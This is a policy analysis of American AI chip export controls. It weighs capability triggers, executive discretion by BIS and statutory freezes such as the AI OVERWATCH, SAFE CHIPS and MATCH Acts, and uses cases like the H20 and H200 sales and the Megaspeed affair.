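Suppose the government wants chip controls to be working before AI can complete a year-long project, or about 2,000 hours of skilled work. If the controls take 18 months to work, the trigger would be a time horizon of about 88 hours if the horizon doubles every four months, or about 337 hours if it doubles every seven. Officials also need time to measure the capability, declare that it has reached the trigger and write the rule. If that takes another six months, the trigger under four-month doubling would fall to about 31 hours.

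The threshold therefore depends on a forecast of the growth rate. If officials assume that capability doubles every seven months and it actually doubles every four, a control that takes 18 months to put in place will take effect almost eight months too late. If they assume four months and the real figure is seven, it will take effect more than a year early. A trigger still depends less on forecasts than a date does, because it responds to measured capability. But a government that tightens controls at 1/23 of the feared level is acting largely on a prediction.

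Steady growth in capability is also an optimistic assumption. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, stress that specific abilities can appear suddenly. OpenAI's o3 solved more than 25 per cent of the problems on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, whereas earlier models had solved 2 per cent. A trigger set at 10 per cent would have given no warning. Dewar and colleagues recommend hedging immediately against surprises of this kind.

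Capability triggers therefore suit controls on finished chips better than controls on chipmaking equipment. With a five-year lag, an equipment trigger would have to be set so low that AI systems would meet it almost immediately. A government that wants equipment controls to matter in the early 2030s has to decide on them now, based on current forecasts.

### Most AI proposals only tighten

The best-known AI triggers are if-then commitments. Karnofsky (2024) gives their general form: if a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y, and will delay releasing the model if necessary. By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would adopt something similar by the AI summit in France in early 2025. An article in the newsletter Transformer compared these commitments to a proposal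 by prominent researchers for a "blueprint" that would match possible capabilities and harms to policy responses in advance.

Other versions add restrictions as AI becomes more capable. Under the 2024 treaty proposal, commitments would take effect when evaluators found "red-line" capabilities. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes triggers that would automatically bring in tighter access controls, independent review, more human oversight or suspension. He leaves any loosening to periodic reviews, for example every three or six months.

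A trigger that only tightens controls is reasonable for most of these proposals because they start with few restrictions. If AI progress stalls, the trigger is never met and there is little to undo. But chip controls already exist. If AI progresses more slowly than the forecast behind them assumed, a tightening trigger will leave them in place, and only a loosening trigger can remove them.

Triggers that loosen controls are harder to design. A single test result can show that AI has reached a given level, but it takes time to show that progress has stalled. If an indicator has been doubling every four months, one missed doubling is weak evidence of a change, whereas two years without a doubling would be strong evidence. A loosening trigger therefore needs a waiting period, which makes it resemble a sunset clause that takes effect only if AI progress stalls. The waiting period should probably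 be long, because mistakenly loosening controls is hard to undo.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, and the developer then has extra duties. Training compute is an input to AI and only a proxy for capability. The European Commission can raise or lower the threshold through a delegated act, which is much quicker than passing a new law. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but no particular measurement obliges the Commission to make one.

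Kolt and colleagues find the same gap in American and Chinese frameworks, which allow for revision but do not specify what information should prompt it. They do not think this is necessarily a defect, since rules that try to anticipate every contingency are bound to miss some. That is a fair defence of discretion, but discretion gives up the main advantage of a trigger, that policymakers settle the response before anyone knows who will lose from it.

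### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's experience shows that a company can drop a capability trigger when competition makes it harder to keep. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards required at each. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment that the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

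Anthropic removed that pledge on 24 February 2026. Its main argument was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited a lack of effective regulation. Another, technical difficulty was that Anthropic had found capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

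Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, since a pause by one company may only change who leads. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a commitment that a company can drop if its rivals keep developing offers little protection in a race. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought the company had broken its word, and that some now consider such promises worthless.

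Anthropic could also change the rule easily, because the policy was voluntary and the company wrote it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, four of them after the pause pledge was removed. A trigger in a statute would be harder to rewrite, and it would bind every company under American law, so domestic rivals would no longer be a problem. But it would not bind Chinese developers, so a law that made American companies pause at a given level of capability would face the same objection that Anthropic raised.

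When the United States tightens export controls on chips, it slows a rival. Officials who fear losing the AI race therefore have a reason to tighten controls early and to resist any trigger that would loosen them, while American chipmakers have the opposite interest.

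## The case for leaving adjustment to the executive

A capability trigger commits a government to a response long before officials know the circumstances they will face. Supporters of executive discretion would instead let officials decide at the time. BIS could then change an export control as soon as the government learned something new, without waiting for an expiry date, a test result or a vote in Congress.

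If AI advances quickly, a government that expects official delays has to act at a much lower level of capability. BIS can avoid most of that delay. While the RESTRICT Act has been stuck in committee since December 2025, BIS has made two major changes to its chip rules, loosening them in January 2026 and tightening them in November.

Officials can also use information they cannot publish. An intelligence report that a company in Singapore is passing chips to China could justify a change that no public benchmark would trigger. Officials can act narrowly, too. In July 2026 the Commerce Department eased controls for a single country, the United Arab Emirates, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*.

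Discretion also gives American negotiators something to offer. If Congress barred BIS from loosening a control, China would have no reason to make concessions to get that control removed.

### The tools that BIS can use

Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before they adopt it. ECRA exempts BIS from this requirement, so BIS can put an interim final rule into effect and take comments afterwards. On 5 December 2024 BIS published two rules aimed at China's chip industry that had already been in force for three days, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

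BIS can use a rule to require a licence for a new product or destination, or to change how officials judge applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the exporter persuades them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its merits. BIS can loosen a control considerably by moving from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, without removing the licence requirement.

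BIS can also let exporters ship without applying for a licence. A licence exception does this for any shipment that meets stated conditions. In October 2023, BIS allowed some chips just below its new limits to go to China if the exporter notified it first, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. A temporary general licence permits a class of transactions for a limited period. BIS issued two in 2023 to protect suppliers working for companies based in less sensitive countries.

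BIS can create a temporary classification for a technology that the control list does not cover. Exporters then need a licence for almost every destination, but the classification lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or adopts a permanent control. This is the only restriction described here that lapses by itself. BIS used it in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images.

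Other tools target particular companies. The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. It named more than 3,400 by September 2025, according to Kharon, a research company. The End-User Review Committee, an inter-agency body chaired by Commerce, decides whom to add. An addition can take effect as soon as the government puts the document on public display, before formal publication, as happened in a recent case reported in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). BIS can act more quietly by telling one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular product or customer.

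Finally, BIS can suspend a rule with a stay or announce that it will not enforce the rule. A stay changes the regulations, but BIS can announce non-enforcement in a press release without changing them.

### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with earlier limits, and it was the only AI chip the company could still sell there. The requirement was to last for the "indefinite future", according to Silicon UK's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Hits Out At US Chip Export Controls* (2025).

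The effective ban lasted about three months. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal over rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. In August President Trump confirmed the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue. Officials also argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which they could also have argued when the ban began in April.

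The H200, which Nvidia had not designed for China, is much more powerful. The Bureau of Industry and Security changed its policy on this chip on 15 January 2026, the month after Trump announced the decision. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and below a limit on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory.

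The exporter has to meet several conditions:

- The sale must not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity that would otherwise serve them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau must not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received.
- The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the country.

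If the exporter cannot certify all this, the presumption of denial applies again.

BIS said that these conditions would keep China's computing capacity from overtaking America's. The cap does limit China's share of the supply, but it rises whenever American customers buy more chips. None of the conditions depends on how capable AI has become or how many chips Chinese factories can make. BIS called the change necessary for "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence" but cited no new evidence about AI capabilities or Chinese chip production. It had written something close to a trigger, with measurable conditions and an automatic default, but chose the wrong measurements for correcting a forecast.

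BIS wrote the rule quickly, but the licences took longer. By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which the Defense Department has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. Nvidia said, however, that the process had taken more than half a year and that it had made only limited shipments. In November it said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

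### Suspending the Affiliates Rule

Before September 2025, a foreign subsidiary of a company on the Entity List was free to buy American goods unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had listed the subsidiary too. When BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, it said it was concerned that listed companies would create new companies to get round the restrictions. From 29 September, the rule applied the restrictions automatically to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed ones.

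Six weeks later BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade truce with China. Trump had met President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, and China had agreed to suspend its export restrictions on rare earths in return.

Under the notice in the Federal Register (2025), the suspension would run from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, and the restrictions would return the next day unless BIS extended it. This works like a sunset clause for the loosening of a control. BIS also promised to keep evaluating the national security interests, though it did not consider the public comments on the rule.

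On 5 November 2026, days before the restrictions were due to return, BIS extended the stay to 10 January 2027. It gave no substantive reason, but the new date matches the end of the extended trade truce, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The default worked only in that it forced BIS to make a decision.

BIS lifted the restrictions because China had something to offer in return. It never claimed that listed companies had stopped using subsidiaries to evade controls. The bargain may still have been a good one, since American manufacturers depend on Chinese rare earths.

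### Eighteen months without a replacement

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days. The rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced models. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told his staff not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

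BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, as Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* recounts. The simpler rule took 18 months. BIS sent a draft to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The old rule stayed in the EAR until November, so companies had to decide how much to risk by ignoring it.

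The confusion spread to controls that BIS still wanted. In 2023 BIS had required licences for chip sales to companies worldwide with Chinese parent companies, and the Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to a different part of the EAR. Holland & Knight (2026) reported in June that exporters had asked whether the requirement still applied, and that BIS had to issue guidance saying it did.

By using a press release, Commerce also bypassed a check by Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the release at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concludes that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to both houses. Congress has 60 days to disapprove a submitted rule under special procedures. Commerce replied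 that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion, but GAO disagreed because Commerce had given its staff a definite order that covered every company.

Chinese companies could rent chips in Southeast Asia that they could not legally buy. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces this gap to October 2023, when BIS barred exports to other countries "for" a Chinese company without specifying whether that included renting out the chips' computing power. In May 2025 BIS warned suppliers to watch for data centres training models for Chinese companies, because of possible military uses, but it did not restrict such rentals generally.

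BIS finally did so in the remote-access rule, which it announced on 16 November 2026 and published three days later. The rule also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. Apart from the worldwide threshold of 12 million TPP, it requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excludes American-owned companies that report their shipments. BIS will review applications case by case and accept comments until 19 January 2027.

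The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. A foreign data centre that starts renting out computing power above the threshold to a Chinese company must get permission, and one that already does so has 90 days to obtain a licence, according to the National Law Review (2026). That makes a mistaken export somewhat easier to correct, at least in countries whose companies want to keep buying American hardware.

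A data centre in Malaysia needs a licence to give Chinese companies access to more than about 750 H200s, yet BIS had already approved the sale of more than a thousand times that number to companies with Chinese ties. An administration could defend both decisions if it wanted to supervise all Chinese access to powerful chips without stopping it. But it is hard to derive both from a single forecast of how much a Chinese lead in AI would matter.

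BIS may also have exceeded its authority. It had advised that renting out computing power fell outside the EAR, since the provider ships nothing to the customer, and had urged Congress to pass a bill giving it authority over such rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls it notable that BIS acted before the bill became law. BIS now argues that the 2023 controls already applied where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it has told violators to come forward. Companies that followed its earlier advice may reasonably ask how long they can rely on the new rule.

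### Evidence, bargaining and scandal

American officials have investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies doing so.

The government had known about Megaspeed for much longer. Commerce began investigating in 2024. According to CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted the company on the Entity List for months, "but Commerce has the pen". Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to Lutnick that he had received a classified warning in May 2026. When reporters asked about the delay, Trump suggested that Lutnick had wanted to avoid a rift with China, according to The National's *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (2026).

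BIS added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the list on 23 November, about two weeks after the story broke. These were BIS's first additions since October 2025, and the government had held off listing the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker CXMT, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). By contrast, BIS added 80 organisations on a single day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*.

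Commerce can partly defend its delay. Its monitoring had identified Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia had stopped selling to the company by June 2025, after BIS asked for its sales records. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. A person familiar with the BIS inquiry denied that Nvidia had intervened, according to the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The delay may therefore have let fewer chips through than critics suppose. But the delay still weakens the argument from secret information, because officials who had that information did not list Megaspeed until the matter became a public embarrassment.

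The table lists the likely reason for each major change since 2023, based on its timing and what officials said. The reasons cannot always be separated. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) notes that Huang personally lobbied Trump to loosen the restrictions. But Huang also argued that the controls had spurred Chinese chipmakers to improve, and that argument may have persuaded officials on its merits.

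| Change | Direction | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| New chip limits, October 2023 | Tighter | Gaps in the 2022 limits |
| H20 licence requirement, April 2025 | Tighter | Fear of diversion to Chinese supercomputers, during a tariff war |
| Diffusion Rule not enforced, May 2025 | Looser | A new administration with different aims |
| H20 sales allowed, July 2025 | Looser | Trade bargaining and lobbying |
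| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Tighter | Concern about evasion through subsidiaries |
| Affiliates Rule suspended, November 2025, and extended, November 2026 | Looser | Trade bargaining |
| H200 case-by-case review, January 2026 | Looser | Lobbying, and a belief that sales strengthen American leadership |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Tighter | A known loophole, made urgent by the scandal |

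BIS seems to learn how companies avoid its controls. In 2023, a year after the first chip limits, it replaced a limit on how fast chips communicate with one on performance density, roughly a chip's computing power for its size. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023) reported that further updates were expected at least once a year. Being able to update the rules this often is an advantage over a statute, since companies had already begun designing chips to fall below the limits.

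It's harder to find a case in which BIS changed a control because AI had progressed faster or slower than expected. BIS justified the remote-access rule by the growth of cloud computing and the danger of circumvention, although METR reported a sharp acceleration in AI research the same month. Classified evidence about AI may have influenced some of these decisions, but outsiders can't check. This is a general problem with the case for discretion, because the secrecy that lets officials act on better information also prevents others from verifying that they did.

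How much this matters depends on how closely decisions follow need. Let *x* be the probability that officials lift a needless control and *y* the probability that they lift a needed one. With *p*, *B* and *C* as before, discretion is better than a permanent control when

(1 − *p*)*xC* > *pyB*.

Suppose there is an even chance that the control is needed, and that officials lift 80 per cent of needless controls and 20 per cent of needed ones. Discretion is then better unless the gain from a needed control is more than four times the loss from a needless one. But if officials lift controls for reasons unrelated to need, they lift both kinds at the same rate, so *x* and *y* are equal. The condition then becomes (1 − *p*)*C* > *pB*, which is true only if the control was not worth having in the first place. A concession from China can still make it worthwhile to lift a control, but it does not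 correct a mistaken forecast.

Bargaining can also make later corrections harder. Once the United States has suspended a control in exchange for rare earths, as it did with the Affiliates Rule, it may lose that supply if it restores the control, even if new evidence shows that the control is needed. BIS can restore the rule without a vote or public comment, but China can respond just as quickly.

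The administration rejects the charge that it has neglected the controls. Bessent, who had criticised Commerce over Megaspeed, said after the remote-access rule that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". A BIS spokesperson pointed to the conditions on H200 licences and said that the agency had regularly told Congress about approvals and rejections. Trump holds that the controls should cover only the most advanced chips and that "selling the other chips is a good thing", as quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

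Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that BIS penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026). He also said that investigators had more leads than they could handle, and the administration asked Congress to raise BIS's enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. These figures are a good answer to the complaint that BIS lets companies break its rules, but not to the complaint that it changes the rules to suit trade negotiations.

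Congress can question officials about their decisions, but usually only afterwards. Lutnick had agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December. On 1 December the White House said he would appear at a rescheduled hearing, with no new date announced, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Will Howard Lutnick testify before the Senate Banking Committee*. Some members of Congress want to take part of the decision away from him. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said in November that a consensus was developing in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid spy scandal*.

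## The case for fixing controls in statute

Supporters of statutory controls want to prevent reversals like those over the H20 and the H200. They propose that Congress write the controls into law and forbid BIS from loosening them, at least for a set period.

### Why denial has to last

A chip control reduces American firms' sales immediately, but it may take up to two and a half years to affect Chinese AI, and a control on chipmaking equipment may take about five years. If a government lifts the control before then, those firms will have lost sales for little benefit.

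Suppose that officials have a chance *h* each year of lifting a control for reasons unrelated to need, and that the control takes *L* years to work. The chance that it survives long enough is

(1 − *h*)^*L*.

If *h* is 30 per cent, a chip control that takes 18 months to work has a 59 per cent chance of surviving that long, but an equipment control that takes five years has only a 17 per cent chance. If a statute cuts *h* to 5 per cent, those chances rise to 93 and 77 per cent. These rates are illustrative, but they show why durability matters most for equipment controls.

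A control that BIS can lift also gives China something to bargain for. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, notes that after Washington allowed H20 sales again, Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy the chip. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, thinks Beijing was probably protecting its own chipmakers and holding out for something better. Within five months Trump had announced the H200 sales. This doesn't prove the tactic worked, but a law against selling better chips would have left Beijing with nothing to hold out for. Fixing controls in statute would also stop a president from trading them away under pressure, as the administration did when it suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for rare earths, though China could still demand something else.

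Supporters also argue from the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. The president controls exports under powers that Congress has delegated. Congress has overruled the executive before, as when it reclassified commercial satellites as defence articles in the defence act for fiscal 1999. Supporters think the decision to supply a rival with the hardware for advanced AI is important enough that Congress should take back the power to make it.

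The value of a freeze depends on how well officials use their discretion. If they are as likely to lift a needed control as a needless one, the freeze is worth having whenever the control is. But legislators must judge the control using a forecast made at the time of the vote, and BIS cannot respond if that forecast proves wrong during the freeze.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The leading proposal is the AI OVERWATCH Act. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, got it through his committee by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced a similar bill in April (U.S. Senate, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026). In June, Mast offered a version of the Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

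Both texts divide data-centre chips into two classes. The "covered" class, which contains the H200, includes any chip with at least 4,800 TPP and some less powerful ones with high performance density or fast memory. BIS could still license covered chips for China, but it would have to send Congress the proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days in summer. It would also have to certify that it had enforceable ways to keep the buyer from supporting China's military or intelligence services, and that the sale would not erode America's lead in total installed computing power.

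BIS would have to refuse every application for "restricted" chips, with no waiver. This class starts at 21,000 TPP, the upper limit of the January rule on H200 sales, and includes Nvidia's top Blackwell chips. It also includes any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that meets the processing limits for covered chips. Nvidia could therefore not design a new chip to fit just under 21,000 TPP, as it designed the H20 to fit under an earlier limit. Oddly, BIS could license an H200 but would have to refuse a weaker covered chip launched in 2027.

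The act would cancel all existing licences for sales of covered chips to China. BIS would then have to reject every new application until 14 days after the Commerce Department sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". In it, the department would have to estimate China's output of advanced chips, say whether China would slow its own chip programme if it could buy American chips, and analyse how capable Chinese AI would be if it relied on domestic chips alone.

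Anyone correcting a mistaken forecast would need these facts, but nothing in the act depends on them, because the temporary ban ends 14 days after the strategy is submitted, whatever it concludes. Neither text sets a deadline for submission, so an administration that wanted a complete ban could withhold the strategy, and one that wanted to sell H200s could submit a cursory version within weeks.

The thresholds for both classes would stay frozen until 24 months after Commerce submitted the strategy. BIS could then change them on four conditions:

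- The change has no adverse effect on national security.
- Commerce consults the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees at least 30 days before the change takes effect.
- Commerce updates the strategy, with other agencies, and sends it to those committees by the same deadline.
- The Operating Committee for Export Policy, an inter-agency body, approves the change by majority vote.

The vote would let other departments block a change that Commerce wanted. The freeze prevents BIS from tightening or loosening the thresholds, but BIS could probably still tighten the controls by adding chips to the relevant categories of its own control list, because the act covers those chips too.

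### Dates that limit loosening

When the 24 months are over, BIS gains the power to redefine the restricted chips. If officials do nothing, China still cannot buy them, whereas under a sunset clause the restriction would lapse.

The SAFE CHIPS Act works in the same way. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced it in December 2025 to extend the existing restrictions for more than two years, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). For 30 months, the bill would bar BIS from loosening the controls. After that, BIS could relax them but would not have to.

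The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment. Representative Michael Baumgartner offered a version in June as a separate *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026). Within 90 days of enactment, and then every year for five years, officials would review which machines and Chinese factories to control. They would have 240 days, with one possible 60-day extension, to persuade allied suppliers to adopt equivalent controls. After that, BIS would apply American rules to the allies' exports.

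The reviewers would also have to work out how to tell whether China makes comparable machines in high volume. That is useful to know because refusing to sell China a machine achieves little once Chinese firms make an equivalent.

Baumgartner's version has a true sunset, since the whole section would expire after five years. But as with the RESTRICT Act, only an instruction from Congress would expire. Rules that BIS had already issued would probably stay in the EAR until BIS changed them.

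| Proposal | What it requires of BIS | For how long | If nobody acts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act, April and June 2026 | Leave the chip thresholds unchanged | 24 months from the strategy | Thresholds and ban continue |
| SAFE CHIPS Act | Keep existing chip restrictions | 30 months | Restrictions continue |
| RESTRICT Act | Refuse licences for advanced chips | Five years | Licence requirement continues, but BIS may approve sales |
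| MATCH Act, June 2026 | Control key equipment and factories | Five years | Existing rules probably continue |

Accounts differ on how long the AI OVERWATCH Act's ban would last. The April and June texts give it no end date. The version that the Senate put into its defence bill in July "extends" President Trump's existing ban for 18 months, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks' office. *Tech* (2026), a press report that the office republished, said this was down from two years, which probably refers to the 24-month freeze.

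The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version that would ban the sales permanently. But Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the ban would last at least 18 months. Both could be right if the ban has no end date but BIS may redefine the banned chips after 18 months.

The shorter period matters because Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029. If the 18 months run from enactment in December 2026, his administration could allow sales from June 2028. Under the June text, it would have to submit the strategy by 20 January 2027 to be able to allow sales before the term ends. A chip control also takes about 18 months to affect Chinese AI, so BIS could lift the ban just as it began to work.

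### The arms-sales model

Mast's notice procedure comes from the Arms Export Control Act. Since 1976 the executive has had to notify Congress before major arms sales, usually 30 days ahead, and Congress can stop a sale by enacting a joint resolution. Khawam reports that members have introduced about 300 such resolutions and that none has blocked a sale. One reason is that the president can veto them.

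Chip sales would be at least as hard to stop. Under Mast's June text, Congress would have to enact its resolution within 30 days of receiving the notice, and the president could take ten of those days to veto it. The text contains no special procedure to force a vote. The Senate's April bill leaves out the resolution and only makes BIS wait.

However, the record of failed resolutions understates Congress's influence over arms sales. The State Department shows proposed sales to the committees in confidence, typically 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. If a committee's chair or senior opposition member places a hold, the department generally does not go ahead until they have settled the concern. But holds have no legal force, and in February 2025 the administration bypassed one and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel.

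Khawam doubts that an informal review like the one for arms sales would develop for chips. The arms sales review survives because both branches gain from it. The executive avoids public fights and the risk that Congress will pass stricter laws. But the AI OVERWATCH Act would constrain an administration that opposes its purpose.

Even so, advance notice would reveal licensing decisions sooner. Lau and colleagues report that licensing records Mast released on 19 November show BIS had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba by May 2026. Under the act, two committees would have received each proposed licence a month before approval.

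Khawam would prefer notice and review for the most advanced chips as well. He argues that a ban reflects one assessment of the threat, and that legislative inertia can keep it in force after the reasons for it no longer apply. The arms-sales law has lasted 50 years partly because it prescribes a procedure and leaves the outcome open. Notice and review would also be easier to correct than a ban if AI progress stalled. But the arms-sales procedure has never formally blocked a sale, so it offers little protection against a determined president, and Khawam concedes that it depends on an executive willing to accept oversight.

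### Objections and replies

According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*, Nvidia and AMD object that broad restrictions would speed up China's own chip industry, as Huang had argued before. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, defended the H200 sales on similar grounds.

There is some evidence against this argument. Beijing has reportedly required companies to buy domestic chips alongside imported ones, which suggests that sales would not end China's effort to develop its own chips. In January the vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association also said that buying Nvidia's chips would not weaken the country's determination to innovate independently, though he had an obvious reason to say so. Sales might still slow the effort, but neither side has shown by how much.

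The White House also objected on grounds of authority. Sacks endorsed a post that called the bill an attack on the president's power over chip exports. The bill would let Congress block a licence but not grant one, so Laura Loomer, a conservative activist, misread it when she warned in January that a Democratic House under Hakeem Jeffries could "greenlight" sales to China. Mast dismissed her criticism as Nvidia's "lobbying talking points". Democrats won the House in November, and Jeffries supports the restrictions.

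Banks replies that the act would only codify Trump's own policy, since Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips. The Blackwell ban would therefore reduce Nvidia's sales only if Trump changed his mind, as he did over the H20. The immediate commercial damage would come from the cancelled H200 licences, although Nvidia has already stopped those shipments and told investors to expect no revenue from China.

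The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad, or to monitor stocks of them, to prevent smuggling. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. That objection became harder to sustain on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use its own location-tracking software.

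### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Supporters have attached all three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The bills are more likely to pass this way than alone, but negotiators can still remove them. The defence bill that the Senate passed in 2025 included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on AI chips. The final version left it out after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

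The Nvidia scandal helped supporters of statutory controls in 2026. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that by early November the White House had added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act and commented on the MATCH Act, but had endorsed neither. Some conservatives remained opposed. Tiahrt's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) urged members to pass the defence bill without the export-control additions, to avoid harming the chip industry.

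On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three bills. He was the last committee chair whose approval they needed, according to people who spoke to Eastland, and the texts had changed little. One change favours equipment makers such as the Dutch company ASML. They could service restricted machines in China with American permission; an earlier version would have banned the work outright.

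Negotiators expected to release the final text within days. Both houses still have to pass it, and Trump could veto it. If it becomes law with the ban intact, BIS would lose the power to loosen the ban until Congress passed another law ending it.

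## Do expiry dates end export controls? The Export Administration Act and its emergencies

Before ECRA, American export controls were based on the Export Administration Act of 1979 (EAA), which let the president control exports of civilian goods with military uses but expired unless Congress periodically renewed it. Congress repeatedly let it lapse. Each time, the president declared a national emergency and kept the regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict commerce during such an emergency.

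### Six emergencies

Presidents had used this method before IEEPA existed. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), a Congressional Research Service (CRS) study, traces it to the 1970s, when Nixon and Ford continued export controls under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 after the export law of the time expired. In 1976 Ford relied on an emergency that Nixon had declared five years earlier over the balance of payments.

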